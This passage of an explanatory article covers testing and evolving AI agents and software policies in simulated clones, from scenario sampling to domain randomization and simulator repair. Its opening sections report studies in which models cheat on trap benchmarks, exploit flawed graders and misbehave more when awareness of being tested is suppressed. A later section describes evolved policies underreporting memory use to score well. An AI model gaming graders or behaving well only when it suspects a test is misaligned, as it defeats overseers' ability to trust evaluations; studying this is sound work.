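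The same post suggests that a cue can distort comparisons between models. On a benchmark made largely of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and the author's impression is that both models exploit weak graders about equally often. If so, the benchmark mostly measured which model was better at spotting a trap.

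*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a larger study by OpenAI researchers, tested agents on long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the test's purpose shifted the rate substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted it in opposite directions. This may be compatible with the honeypot result, because the line in that experiment hinted at a purpose by saying that the benchmark measured behavior. Comparing that line with one that only says the agent is being evaluated would help test this explanation.

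A result of "no change" is also hard to interpret if the agent was already suspicious. Suppose an agent cheats 10% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% when it doesn't, and is already suspicious in 90% of test runs. Its cheating rate is then 13%. An announcement that makes it suspicious every time lowers the rate to 10%. Detecting that three-point difference with 80% probability would take nearly 1,800 runs with the announcement and as many without. If the same agent is suspicious in only 10% of live tasks, it cheats in 37% of them. The announcement would seem to have almost no effect, even though the agent's suspicion hid most of its cheating from the test.

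Removing suspicion is therefore more informative than adding it. Researchers can do this inside a model by suppressing patterns of activity associated with awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says that removing awareness increased covert harmful behavior and injecting it reduced that behavior. In the talk's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests much less but misbehaved more when researchers suppressed a pattern associated with "fake or suspicious content". Ivanov quotes a similar result from an Anthropic system card, a moderate increase in misaligned behavior. These experiments are harder to interpret than changing a line in a prompt, because a pattern for fake content might also help a model avoid, say, a fraudulent email. Suppressing unrelated patterns equally strongly would be a useful comparison.

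Even a perfect experiment on the cue leaves C₀ − L unknown. Testers can make a clone more realistic, for instance by replaying recorded traffic, which OpenAI has found lowers models' awareness of being tested. They can also check whether a model can tell the clone's transcripts from live ones. But *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that validating any measure of awareness requires data from deployment.

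Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of their models had lower success rates in evaluations than in comparable production situations, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test, which suggests that they were trying to pass a different test. Because the production situations were not identical to the evaluations, part of the gap may come from differences in the tasks.

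## How are the test scenarios chosen?

Even a perfect clone gives misleading scores if its test scenarios differ from live use. Suppose that live use consists of several types of case. Type k makes up a share p_k of all cases, and agent a has an average score of s_k(a) on that type. The agent's live fitness is then

L(a) = Σ p_k s_k(a)

If type k has a different share q_k in the scenario suite, the suite estimates Σ q_k s_k(a) instead. Adding scenarios in the same proportions makes this estimate more precise but no closer to L(a).

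Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would get about 84% of them right. With the opposite mix, it would get about 62%.

The mix of tasks can also change which agent scores highest. In *WebForge*, a suite of 934 web tasks written and built by AI agents, Gemini 3 Flash completed 67.1% of tasks and Kimi K2.5 completed 66.4%. The table shows each agent's scores in two of the seven categories, and its totals for two imaginary companies that need only those two kinds of work.

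| Model | Information retrieval | Platform management | 80% retrieval, 20% management | 20% retrieval, 80% management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 73.0 | 65.2 |

Part of each difference may be due to chance, since the categories have only 160 and 131 tasks. But if the differences are real, each company should choose a different model, and the overall scores don't show this.

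Testers sometimes choose scenarios to find faults rather than to estimate live fitness. Zhao warns against confusing the two purposes, because some faults hardly ever matter. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A suite full of hard cases helps testers find faults, but its raw score is a poor estimate of live fitness.

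### Sampling in proportion to live use

The most direct way to estimate live fitness is to include each kind of case as often as it occurs in live use. Software engineers call a list of the things users do, with the probability of each, an operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described how to build one. A later article, StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, applies the method to a call-forwarding service:

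1. List the operations the system performs, such as processing a fax call.
2. Estimate how often each one occurs, using business records, an earlier release or measurements in the field.
3. Divide the test cases in the same proportions. Fax calls made up 17% of use, so they received 85 of the 500 test cases.
4. Within each operation, choose with equal probability among groups of inputs that the software handles differently.
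5. Run the tests in random order at these frequencies, with adjustments for critical operations.

The fourth step is a problem when testing AI agents. In ordinary software, the inputs in one group usually produce the same behavior, so it matters little which one the tester picks. Language models are less predictable. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. A profile for an AI agent therefore has to include how users phrase their requests as well as what they want.

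Usage logs are also incomplete. Zhao notes that they contain few examples of rare tasks, that privacy rules limit what a company can record, and that only some users give feedback. Users may also have stopped asking the incumbent for things it does badly, in which case the logs understate how often they would ask a better agent for those things.

Even an accurate log leaves the share of each request type uncertain if the log is short. If 3 of 100 recorded requests are of some type, its true share could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a range for each share so that the final result includes this uncertainty, and the ranges narrow as the log grows.

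Musa's method fixes the number of tests for each operation, which makes it a form of stratified sampling. This prevents an operation from being overrepresented by chance, as it could be with simple random sampling, but the gain in precision is often modest. Suppose half of all cases are lookups, where an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and half are purchases, where it succeeds 50% of the time. The standard error of its overall score is about 3.2 percentage points with 200 random cases and about 2.9 with exactly 100 cases of each operation.

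The larger benefit is a separate score for each type, which lets the tester recalculate the total if the live mix changes. This works best if the cases within a type are about equally hard, so *More Agents, More Reliable?* divides cases by task type, difficulty and available evidence. Testers can also give some types more than their share of the tests, such as those whose results vary most. *DeepSample* (2024) describes a long line of research on such unequal sampling in software testing.

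### Covering combinations of conditions

Proportional sampling can miss unusual combinations of conditions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a test suite for an AI system must be complete as well as representative. Complete coverage quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a shopping agent may face three network conditions, three stock levels, a valid or expired login, and a page with or without a pop-up. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, and each additional condition at least doubles the number.

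Combinatorial testing covers every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. In the nine tests below for the shopping agent, any two entries from different columns, such as a slow network and an expired login, appear together at least once.

| Test | Network | Stock | Login | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Plenty | Valid | No |
| 2 | Fast | Last item | Valid | Yes |
| 3 | Fast | Sold out | Expired | No |
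| 4 | Slow | Plenty | Valid | Yes |
| 5 | Slow | Last item | Expired | No |
| 6 | Slow | Sold out | Valid | No |
| 7 | Failing | Plenty | Expired | Yes |
| 8 | Failing | Last item | Valid | No |
| 9 | Failing | Sold out | Valid | Yes |

A suite like this is called a covering array, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists tools that generate them, including ACTS and PICT. The method assumes that most failures involve only a few interacting conditions, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains. An agent that fails only when the network is slow, one item is left and a pop-up appears would pass all nine tests. Covering every combination of three conditions would catch this failure but needs at least 18 tests.

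The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the conditions. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) gives the example of testing a model that answers questions about images by altering both the image and the text. If the version of the image is one factor and the version of the text is another, covering all pairs means testing every altered image with every altered text. If the type and strength of each alteration are separate factors, a much smaller suite also counts as covering all pairs. *M$^3$-Test* therefore judges a reduced suite by how many known failures it finds, as well as by its coverage.

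A covering array doesn't estimate live fitness either. A third of the tests above involve a sold-out item, which may be rare in the real shop. Reweighting the results can't fully correct this, because the tests leave out 27 of the 36 combinations.

### Oversampling rare cases

Suppose a shopping agent orders twice whenever the bank's confirmation arrives late, which happens in 1 of 1,000 live purchases. A suite of 200 random purchases has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of including no late confirmation and so missing the fault. The suite would need about 3,000 purchases to have a 95% chance of including at least one late confirmation.

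The tester can instead delay the confirmation in half of the 200 scenarios and correct for this afterward. The weight of each result is the live share of that kind of case divided by its share of the suite. Late confirmations get a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and ordinary purchases get 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The estimated live failure rate is

(0.002 × late failures + 1.998 × ordinary failures) / 200

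If the agent fails in all 100 late cases and in 10 of the 100 ordinary ones, the estimate is 10.1%. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average if the shares are correct.

The test now shows that the agent fails every time a confirmation is late, and that this adds only 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate. Whether the fault is worth fixing depends on how much damage it does. If the resulting double order does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary failure, this fault does as much damage as all the ordinary failures combined.

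The failure rate for ordinary purchases is now estimated less precisely. They make up 100 scenarios instead of 200, which raises the standard error from about 2.1 to 3.0 points. However, fewer late confirmations, rather than half of the suite, would be enough to find this fault. With 20 of them, the standard error would be only about 2.2 points, and the test would still have a 99% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one late confirmation out of five.

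The weights are especially important during a search. Without them, the agent's failure rate in the half-and-half suite would be 55%. A new candidate that never orders twice but fails in 30% of ordinary purchases would have an unweighted failure rate of only 15%. The search would therefore select it over the original agent, even though its live failure rate would be about three times the original agent's.

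To use this method, the tester has to know that the rare case exists and roughly how often it occurs. A log of 10,000 purchases would contain about ten late confirmations, give or take three, so the weight could easily be wrong by 30%. The clone also has to be able to reproduce the case. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues) describes copies of 11 websites in which a tester can switch on slow responses or particular errors, such as a ride-hailing site failing to find a driver. Testers usually can't trigger these conditions on a live site.

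Even a large test suite can have too few dangerous cases to measure how well an agent handles them, unless testers deliberately include more. Only 13 of the 934 tasks in *WebForge* involve a permanent action without an obvious warning, such as deleting an account with no confirmation. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, completed 3 of the 13, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 5% to 54%. Testers can use the task generator to produce more of these tasks.

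### Searching for scenarios that defeat the candidate

An automated search can find problems that nobody thought to include. It uses the same loop as the search for agents, but keeps the agent fixed and varies the scenario. In each round, it keeps the scenarios in which the agent did worst and makes new variations of them.

The main difficulty is that a search for the worst case often finds one that is unrealistic or impossible. For any eviction policy that makes no random choices, some sequence of requests gives a hit rate of zero. For example, if the database has one more page than fits in memory, each request can be for the page the policy has just evicted. Such a sequence exists for good and bad policies alike, so finding it doesn't help in choosing between them.

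It is more useful to look for scenarios in which the candidate does much worse than another agent, such as the incumbent, because the comparison shows that a better result was possible. The search can also be limited to conditions recorded in the live environment, though this may rule out realistic events that haven't happened yet. *WebForge* checks directly that its tasks are possible by having an AI agent follow the intended solution in a real browser, and it repairs or discards the task if the solution fails. This kind of check would suit adversarial scenarios too.

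A search may also find a fault in the clone instead of the agent, so someone has to examine the failures before a new candidate is bred to avoid them. The number of failures found doesn't indicate how often the agent will fail after deployment. Fifty variations on one bad request sequence may share one cause, and testers may not know how often they occur in the live environment. Testers can still require every candidate to pass such a case without including it in the average score.

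### Evolving scenarios alongside agents

As the agents improve, scenarios that used to defeat them become too easy and no longer separate good candidates from bad ones. Co-evolution addresses this by running two searches at once, one for agents that do well in the current scenarios and one for scenarios that are hard for the current agents.

If the second search rewards only failure, impossible scenarios score highest. A common alternative is to reward scenarios that some agents pass and others fail. For example, if a fraction p of the agents pass, the scenario's score can be p(1 − p), which is zero when all agents pass or all fail, and highest when half pass.

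Co-evolution can also cause agents to repeatedly gain and lose the same abilities. Suppose the scenarios shift toward queries that read a whole table, so the search produces eviction policies that handle those queries well but are bad at keeping frequently used pages. If the scenarios then shift toward frequently used pages, the policies lose their ability to handle whole-table reads. Keeping an archive of old scenarios and testing each new agent on a sample of them reduces this problem.

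Scores from different generations aren't comparable, because the scenarios have changed. A policy with a hit rate of 70% in round 50 may be better or worse than one with 80% in round 10. To measure progress, testers need a fixed suite of scenarios that neither search can influence. The suite should represent live use, since co-evolved scenarios are hard by design.

### Suites that vary the environment itself

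Most suites change the task but keep the same website or software. Three recent suites also change the environment.

*WebForge* adds pop-up advertisements, cookie dialogs and network delays to its generated websites. The 14 model configurations tested scored between 12.7% and 75.9%, but the study does not run the same agents without these disturbances, so their effect on the scores is unknown. The evidence that the results transfer beyond these websites is also weak, because it comes from comparing the ranking of only three models. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored higher than GPT-5.2. An independent benchmark of 100 hard web tasks ranked the first two the same way, but the model in third place was GPT-5, not GPT-5.2. The generated sites also have no servers behind them, so they can't test how agents handle prices that change by the second or a document that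 several users are editing.

*TimeWarp* isolates the effect of the environment better. It has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different periods. The goals and data stay the same, so differences in an agent's score come from the version, apart from random variation. Given screenshots with labels on the buttons and links, the small model Qwen-3 VL 8B completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version. When it read the pages as text, its scores varied by only 7 to 8 points, probably because the sites' appearance changed more than the underlying text.

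The researchers also trained a small text model, Qwen-3 4B, to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts. The table shows the percentage of test tasks it completed in each version.

| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
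| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 raised the score on that version by one point but roughly halved the score on version 5. Training on five versions improved the score even on the sixth, which was not used in training. Some of that improvement probably came from having about five times as many examples, not only from their variety.

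*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce many versions of an environment automatically. A language model planned changes to a simulated online store, and a coding agent carried them out. Each chain of versions first adds features, then adds shortcuts that combine existing steps, and finally removes something, such as the customer's address book. Fifty chains of four versions gave 200 environments, with 15 tasks for each. The changes follow a plan and don't respond to the tested agents' weaknesses, so this isn't co-evolution.

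The scores varied widely, but Li and colleagues tested agents on only one of the 50 chains. GPT-5 completed 56.4% of the steps in the original store, 64.6% and 77.1% after the two rounds of additions, and 45.4% after the removal. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell steadily from 52.9% to 46.2%. Four of the five models did worst after the removal, which suggests that missing features are especially hard to handle. But each version has its own tasks, so the last set may have been harder. Each version also has only 15 tasks, so a model that went from complete success to complete failure on two of them would see its average fall by 13 points.

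### Keeping some scenarios out of the search

A search tends to produce agents fitted to the scenarios used to score them. Cheng and colleagues searched for programs that schedule jobs on cheap cloud machines, which the provider can take back at any time. When they scored programs on a single pattern of machine availability, the resulting program did worse on other patterns. Testing on several patterns reduced the problem.

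Testers can detect this kind of overfitting by dividing their scenarios into three sets:

- The search set scores every candidate.
- The selection set compares a small number of finalists.
- The final test set measures the chosen agent once.

The selection and final test sets have to be separate because of the optimizer's curse. The winning agent's score on the selection set is probably inflated, and a fresh test removes the inflation.

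How the tester divides the scenarios also matters. If 1,000 tasks cover ten shops, a random split puts tasks from every shop in every set. An agent that has learned where each shop puts its checkout button will do well in the final test, even if it would fail in an eleventh shop. Splitting by site keeps entire shops out of the search. According to *WebForge*, the agent Browser Use had a reported score of about 90% on a benchmark with 15 websites but scored only 30% on one with 136. Stricter human grading in the larger benchmark may explain part of that drop.

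Splitting by time means searching on older scenarios and testing on newer ones. In *TimeWarp*, training on version 1 would have seemed to help slightly if tested on new tasks in version 1, but a test on version 5 would have shown that it did serious harm. The right split depends on where the agent will work. A policy for one database needs to handle next month's queries, but not other companies' databases.

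A held-out set also becomes less reliable with use. Each time a team uses a score to decide what to change, information about the set influences the next agent, even if the search never runs on those scenarios. Suppose a team tries 50 versions on the same 200 scenarios and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 50 have a true success rate of 70% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 77% without any real improvement. Teams can slow this by limiting the number of tests, reporting only whether an agent passed a threshold, and regularly replacing old scenarios with new ones from live use.

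Detailed results reveal more about the test scenarios than a single score does. Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of feedback in their cloud-scheduling search. With only the total cost, the search reduced costs by 7.7%. With details of the five worst scenarios, the reduction was 13.0%. With a full breakdown of every scenario, it was 10.2%, a drop they attribute to overfitting. Some feedback helps a search, but a final test set should provide as little as possible.

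A public test set may have lost some of its value before the first test, because the language model that writes the candidates may have been trained on it or on a published solution. In another of Cheng and colleagues' searches, the system started from random scheduling of database transactions and reached the best published method, probably because the model had been trained on the paper. Scenarios recorded after the model's training data was collected avoid this problem.

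## How can evolution be steered toward agents that work outside the clone?

Held-out scenarios can show that an agent has overfitted to its tests, but only after the search is over. Researchers have also changed the search to favor agents likely to work in the live environment. They can vary the clone so that candidates cannot rely on its inaccurate parts, learn to predict which candidates the clone scores inaccurately, or correct the clone during the search. Most of these ideas come from robotics, and a few have been tried on computer systems.

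### Noise and minimal simulation

The simplest approach is to add random noise to a simulator, in the hope that an agent that copes with noise will also cope with the simulator's mistakes. Jakobi and colleagues tested this in 1995 on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They evolved controllers to avoid obstacles or approach a lamp, with five runs at each of three levels of simulated noise. They ran the controllers on the real robot and scored how closely its behavior matched the simulation, with 10 as a perfect match.

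| Simulated noise | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and the samples are small, but individual failures show why both extremes did worse. One controller evolved without noise circled the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it ended up hitting objects. Candidates can also exploit noise if it is present in every trial. One controller evolved with double noise moved toward the lamp only when noise happened to raise the readings of two light sensors at once. The real sensors were too steady for this, and the robot mostly jittered from side to side.

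Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a method that avoids this problem, called minimal simulation. It divides a simulator into two parts. The base set contains the interactions with the world that an agent needs for its task, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The implementation aspects are everything else that the simulator must include in order to run, but that has no basis in reality. The method has three steps:

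1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task and build a simple model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so widely that the only practical strategy is to ignore it.
3. Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial, by enough to cover the likely errors in the model.

Each candidate's fitness is its average score over several trials. A candidate that relies on an implementation aspect does well in some trials and badly in others, so it loses to one that does well in all of them.

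Simulated conditions have to vary between trials, not only within them. Suppose a database simulator adds a random error of up to 10 microseconds to each 100-microsecond disk read. Reads still average 100 microseconds in every trial, and an eviction policy can come to depend on that average. If the simulator instead draws a new average for each trial, from 50 to 500 microseconds, the policy has to work on both fast and slow disks.

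Jakobi first used the method to evolve a Khepera controller for a T-shaped maze. A light shines on the robot from one side as it enters, and at the junction the robot has to turn toward that side. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and didn't contain a T-shaped maze. The simulated robot drove down a straight corridor, and the program then moved it to the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. To the robot's short-range sensors, this looks almost the same as a real junction, except that a wall is behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. The simulator therefore gave that section of wall high, low or random sensor readings, depending on the trial, so that no reliable controller could use it.

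The search took about four hours and covered the equivalent of 17 months of real trials. The evolved controller then turned in the correct direction in all 60 real trials. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

In a second experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square under flickering lights. Earlier controllers, evolved on the real machine, were about 80% reliable in steady light and failed completely when the lights flickered. The minimal simulation specified only a range of brightness for each surface and varied how it generated values within that range. The controller evolved in this simulation succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. Each experiment tested only one evolved controller, so the results show that these two controllers were reliable but not how often the method produces a reliable controller.

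The main drawback is that the search becomes harder. When Jakobi tried the type of controller from the earlier camera experiments, repeated runs failed to produce a reliable one, and the search succeeded only with a different design. The developer also has to recognize every implementation aspect, because a candidate can still exploit any that are left fixed. Mouret and colleagues object that the method has no general procedure for choosing what to vary or by how much, so it takes a lot of trial and error, especially for legged robots.

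A looser version of this approach has worked outside the laboratory. Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, evolved controllers for small boats in a simulator without fluid physics. They varied motor strength and the number of boats from trial to trial, and added sensor errors and water currents. They then tested the three best controllers for each of four tasks on up to ten real boats in open water, and the controllers performed about as well as they had in simulation.

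### Domain randomization

The main successor to minimal simulation is domain randomization, which is now common in robotics. The developer chooses a range for each of the simulator's adjustable settings, and each trial draws a new combination of values from these ranges, as in Muratore and colleagues' experiments with the tilting plate and the balanced pole. A candidate's fitness is usually its average score across trials.

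*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reviews the main results. In an early one, a vision system trained only on artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Later, a robot hand manipulated a real Rubik's Cube after training in a simulator that varied its settings over wider ranges as the controller improved.

An agent can have a good average score and still do very poorly under rare settings. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that this is unacceptable if safety or regulation requires the agent to work in those settings too. The alternative is to score each candidate by its worst result. In the made-up example below, three eviction policies run under three kinds of load, and the percentages in the headings show each load's share of the trials.

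| Policy | Light load (60%) | Heavy load (30%) | Heavy load with whole-table reads (10%) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 70 | 30 | 80.4 | 30 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 40 | 83.5 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 70 | 78.4 | 70 |

A search that tests only light load selects A, a search on the average selects B, and a search on the worst case selects C. If the live load is always light, B scores 4 points lower than A, and C scores 14 points lower than A. This is the trade-off between robustness and peak performance, in which a policy that has to work under many conditions gives up some of the performance it could achieve under one.

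Some methods compromise between the average and the worst case. EPOpt scores a candidate by its average over a chosen fraction of its trials, taking the worst ones. If that fraction is a fifth, C beats B in the example by 74.0 to 62.5, but if it is half, B wins by 77.0 to 76.8. Another method trains an opponent to find the conditions in which the agent does worst. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) warns that an opponent without limits can always create situations in which the agent cannot succeed, so the developer has to restrict the opponent's power. In He and Xu's judgment, the caution that such methods produce is useful if the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise it lowers performance unnecessarily.

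The choice of ranges matters even when the score is an average. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid robot. The typical error in forward speed was 0.20 meters per second with the reference ranges, 0.27 with wider ones and 0.35 with narrower ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning were similar for all three. The researchers had adjusted the reference ranges to balance robustness and accuracy on this robot, so the lower error in forward speed is not surprising. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that more randomization makes a driving policy more robust but limits its best performance.

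Developers can reduce this drawback by measuring what they can before randomizing the rest. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends this for tasks that require precision, along with testing at both the expected settings and settings kept out of training. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot whose controllers worked on the real machine only after researchers improved the simulator's model of the motors and randomized what remained uncertain.

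Cloth is harder still because simulators model it poorly. In one study from the same survey, a robot trained with randomization succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task but about 40% on diagonal folding.

Randomization also can't remove an error that is the same under every setting. Dwivedula and colleagues evolved caching policies in a simulator that relied on each policy to report how much memory its records used. The policies consistently reported too little and so exceeded their memory budget. After 50 iterations, they appeared 3% to 5.1% better than a simple policy that evicts the oldest item. Changing the disk speed or the workload would not have exposed the error, because underreporting helps in every trial, so the simulator has to measure memory use itself.

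Some methods use data from the real robot to choose the ranges over which simulator settings vary. SimOpt, for example, adjusts the distribution of these settings until simulated movements match recorded ones. This makes the variation more realistic but requires trials on the real robot, which static randomization avoids.

The robotics evidence also has a general weakness. He and Xu examined one main claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, including transfer between tasks and between robots. Most of the comparisons isolated what was being transferred, but only 15 also reported how much the results varied, and they found no independent replications.

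### The transferability approach

With a small number of real trials, a search can also learn which candidates the simulator gets wrong. The roboticists Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed this idea as the transferability approach. It assumes that a simulator is accurate for some candidates and inaccurate for others, and that the difference is predictable. For a walking robot, Mouret and colleagues describe the following procedure:

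1. Run a few controllers both in simulation and on the robot, and measure how far the two paths differ.
2. Use these results to predict the disagreement for every other candidate from its simulated behavior, described by the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
3. Select candidates on two goals at once, distance in simulation and predicted agreement with reality.
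4. Every 20 generations, run the candidate that differs most from the rest on the robot, and update the predictions.
5. At the end, take the controller that walks farthest in simulation among those with predicted agreement above a chosen threshold.

The prediction in the second step can be quite simple. The researchers used a weighted average of the disagreements measured so far:

D̂(x) = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

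Here Dᵢ is the measured disagreement for tested controller i, and the weight wᵢ is larger when that controller's simulated behavior is closer to that of the new candidate x. Suppose one tested gait had a disagreement of 0.1 meters and another had 0.9 meters, and the new gait is three times as far from the second as from the first. If the weights are inversely proportional to the square of the distance, the predicted disagreement is 0.18 meters.

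*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) reports the results for the four-legged robot, measured over ten seconds of walking.

| Search method | Distance in simulation | Distance on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 1.29 m | 0.41 m |
| Transferability approach | 1.19 m | 1.09 m |

The approach performed 0.10 meters worse in simulation but 0.68 meters better in reality. It used 200,000 simulated evaluations and only 11 tests on the robot.

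Mouret and colleagues also tried other ways to use a small number of real trials. They evolved controllers directly on the robot, adjusted the best controller from simulation in ten small steps on the robot, and trained models to predict the real walking distance. The transferability approach produced the best real gaits. They argue that predicting the distance means learning the physics of walking from a handful of trials, whereas a simple rule may be enough to predict disagreement between the simulation and the robot. One such rule might be that gaits with very fast leg movements don't transfer.

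This robot's controller had only two adjustable numbers, so the researchers could check their assumption by mapping almost the whole range of gaits, with 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulator had four main groups of good gaits, but the robot seemed to have only one. The good gaits in simulation and on the robot overlapped in a small region, where gaits covered more than 0.9 meters in both. A search in simulation alone could easily settle on a group that didn't work on the robot.

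Because the method is cautious, its search missed both the best gait in simulation and the best gait in reality, each of which covered about 1.5 meters. The method penalizes any disagreement between simulation and reality, so it also avoids candidates that would do better in reality than in simulation. For instance, a database policy that reduced waiting between queries might look mediocre in a simulator that leaves out this waiting. The method would then treat the policy's good live result as a reason to avoid similar policies.

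Researchers have since used the approach on six-legged and two-legged robots, with no more than 25 real tests. Applying it to evolved programs would require a good description of their behavior, since two programs can have similar code and act very differently. For an eviction policy, the description might include how many pages it examines before each eviction and how many of the pages it evicts are dirty. A few live trials would probably also cover much less of the variety among programs than they would among gaits with two adjustable numbers.

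### Repairing the simulator during the search

A search can also try to correct the simulator's errors instead of avoiding them. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* describes an early system by Grefenstette and Ramsey in which a simulator ran continuously on the robot. The system adjusted the simulator's settings to match the robot's experience, evolved new rules in the simulator, and switched to those that seemed likely to improve performance.

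Cheng and colleagues applied this idea to PostgreSQL and used AI models to rewrite both the simulator's code and the policies. Testing one eviction policy in the real database takes over an hour, because it requires recompiling PostgreSQL (3 minutes), loading the benchmark data (30 minutes) and running the queries (30 minutes). Fifty tests would take more than two days.

Their method has two loops. The inner loop searches for eviction policies in a simulator. It runs for 50 iterations and starts from PBM-Sampling, the best existing policy, which estimates when running queries will next need each page. The outer loop improves the simulator:

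1. An AI model changes the simulator, using PostgreSQL's own code as a guide.
2. The inner loop evolves policies in the new version.
3. The system adds the best policies to PostgreSQL, checks them with unit tests and measures their performance.
4. It uses these measurements to rank the simulators and decide what to change next.

The outer loop ran for five generations. The researchers made the first simulator with an AI coding tool, giving the tool only PostgreSQL's default policy as an example. This simulator trapped the search because it left out the progress of running queries. The looser versions that followed allowed unrealistic scans of every page in memory.

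Adding more existing policies as examples helped with both problems. The AI model received the code and performance measurements for the default policy and two versions of PBM. These examples showed which information a policy can obtain in PostgreSQL and which techniques are practical there. The outer loop then added data about query progress to the simulator.

The real runs also showed that writing dirty pages causes delays that the hit rate doesn't measure, so the outer loop added waiting time to the score. The final simulator also includes the background process that writes dirty pages to disk.

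The best evolved policy examines a random sample of 30 pages, compared with 20 for PBM-Sampling. It looks for pages that running queries won't need soon, preferring clean pages that have not been used recently. On the real database, it achieved up to a 19.8% higher hit rate than the best existing policy, and 11.4% less data moved to and from disk. Each result is an average of three runs.

This is good evidence that a policy evolved in a repaired simulator can improve the real software. It is weaker evidence of how much the repairs contributed, because the researchers compared the final policy with existing ones, not with one from an equally long search in the unrepaired simulator. The final test also used a standard benchmark, TPC-H, instead of live traffic. TPC-H consists of large analytical queries, run here on about 10 GB of data. A shop's database handles many small updates, which constantly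 create dirty pages, so the policy's gain there could be larger or smaller.

The method takes considerable work to set up. The outer loop for this one problem required about 5,000 lines of code.

### When the score needs repair

The same team's index search began with PostgreSQL's estimate of query cost, which proved misleading. Of two existing methods tested on TPC-H, DB2Advis reduced the estimated cost by 49.7% and Extend by 42.6%. But when Cheng and colleagues ran the queries, DB2Advis was about 8% slower. A search that used the estimate would have favored the slower method.

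Here the outer loop changed the score instead of a simulator. It tried several measures, including a mixture of estimated cost and query time, and compared them with real performance. Query time alone worked best once the researchers had reduced measurement noise. The resulting method made queries 6.3% faster than the best existing method on the TPC-DS benchmark, although its estimated cost reduction was about nine percentage points smaller. On TPC-H, it made queries 5.8% faster and chose the indexes in 3.4 seconds instead of 7.3.

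A score that starts out accurate can also become misleading as the search moves on. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from protein design, in which a fixed model predicted how brightly variants of a protein would glow. As the search moved away from the proteins the model was trained on, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

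The system in *Janus* therefore evolves lightweight scoring programs alongside the candidates. A language model writes the scoring programs, and the system keeps those that best identify the top candidates in the trusted results so far. These scores only decide which candidates to test next, and a candidate can't become a parent until it has passed the resource-intensive test. Across five design problems, the system reached 99% of an ordinary search's improvement with 59.1% fewer resource-intensive tests on average. In these problems, though, the resource-intensive test was generally a detailed simulation, so the results don't show that the final designs would work in reality.

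### Whether a repair is correct

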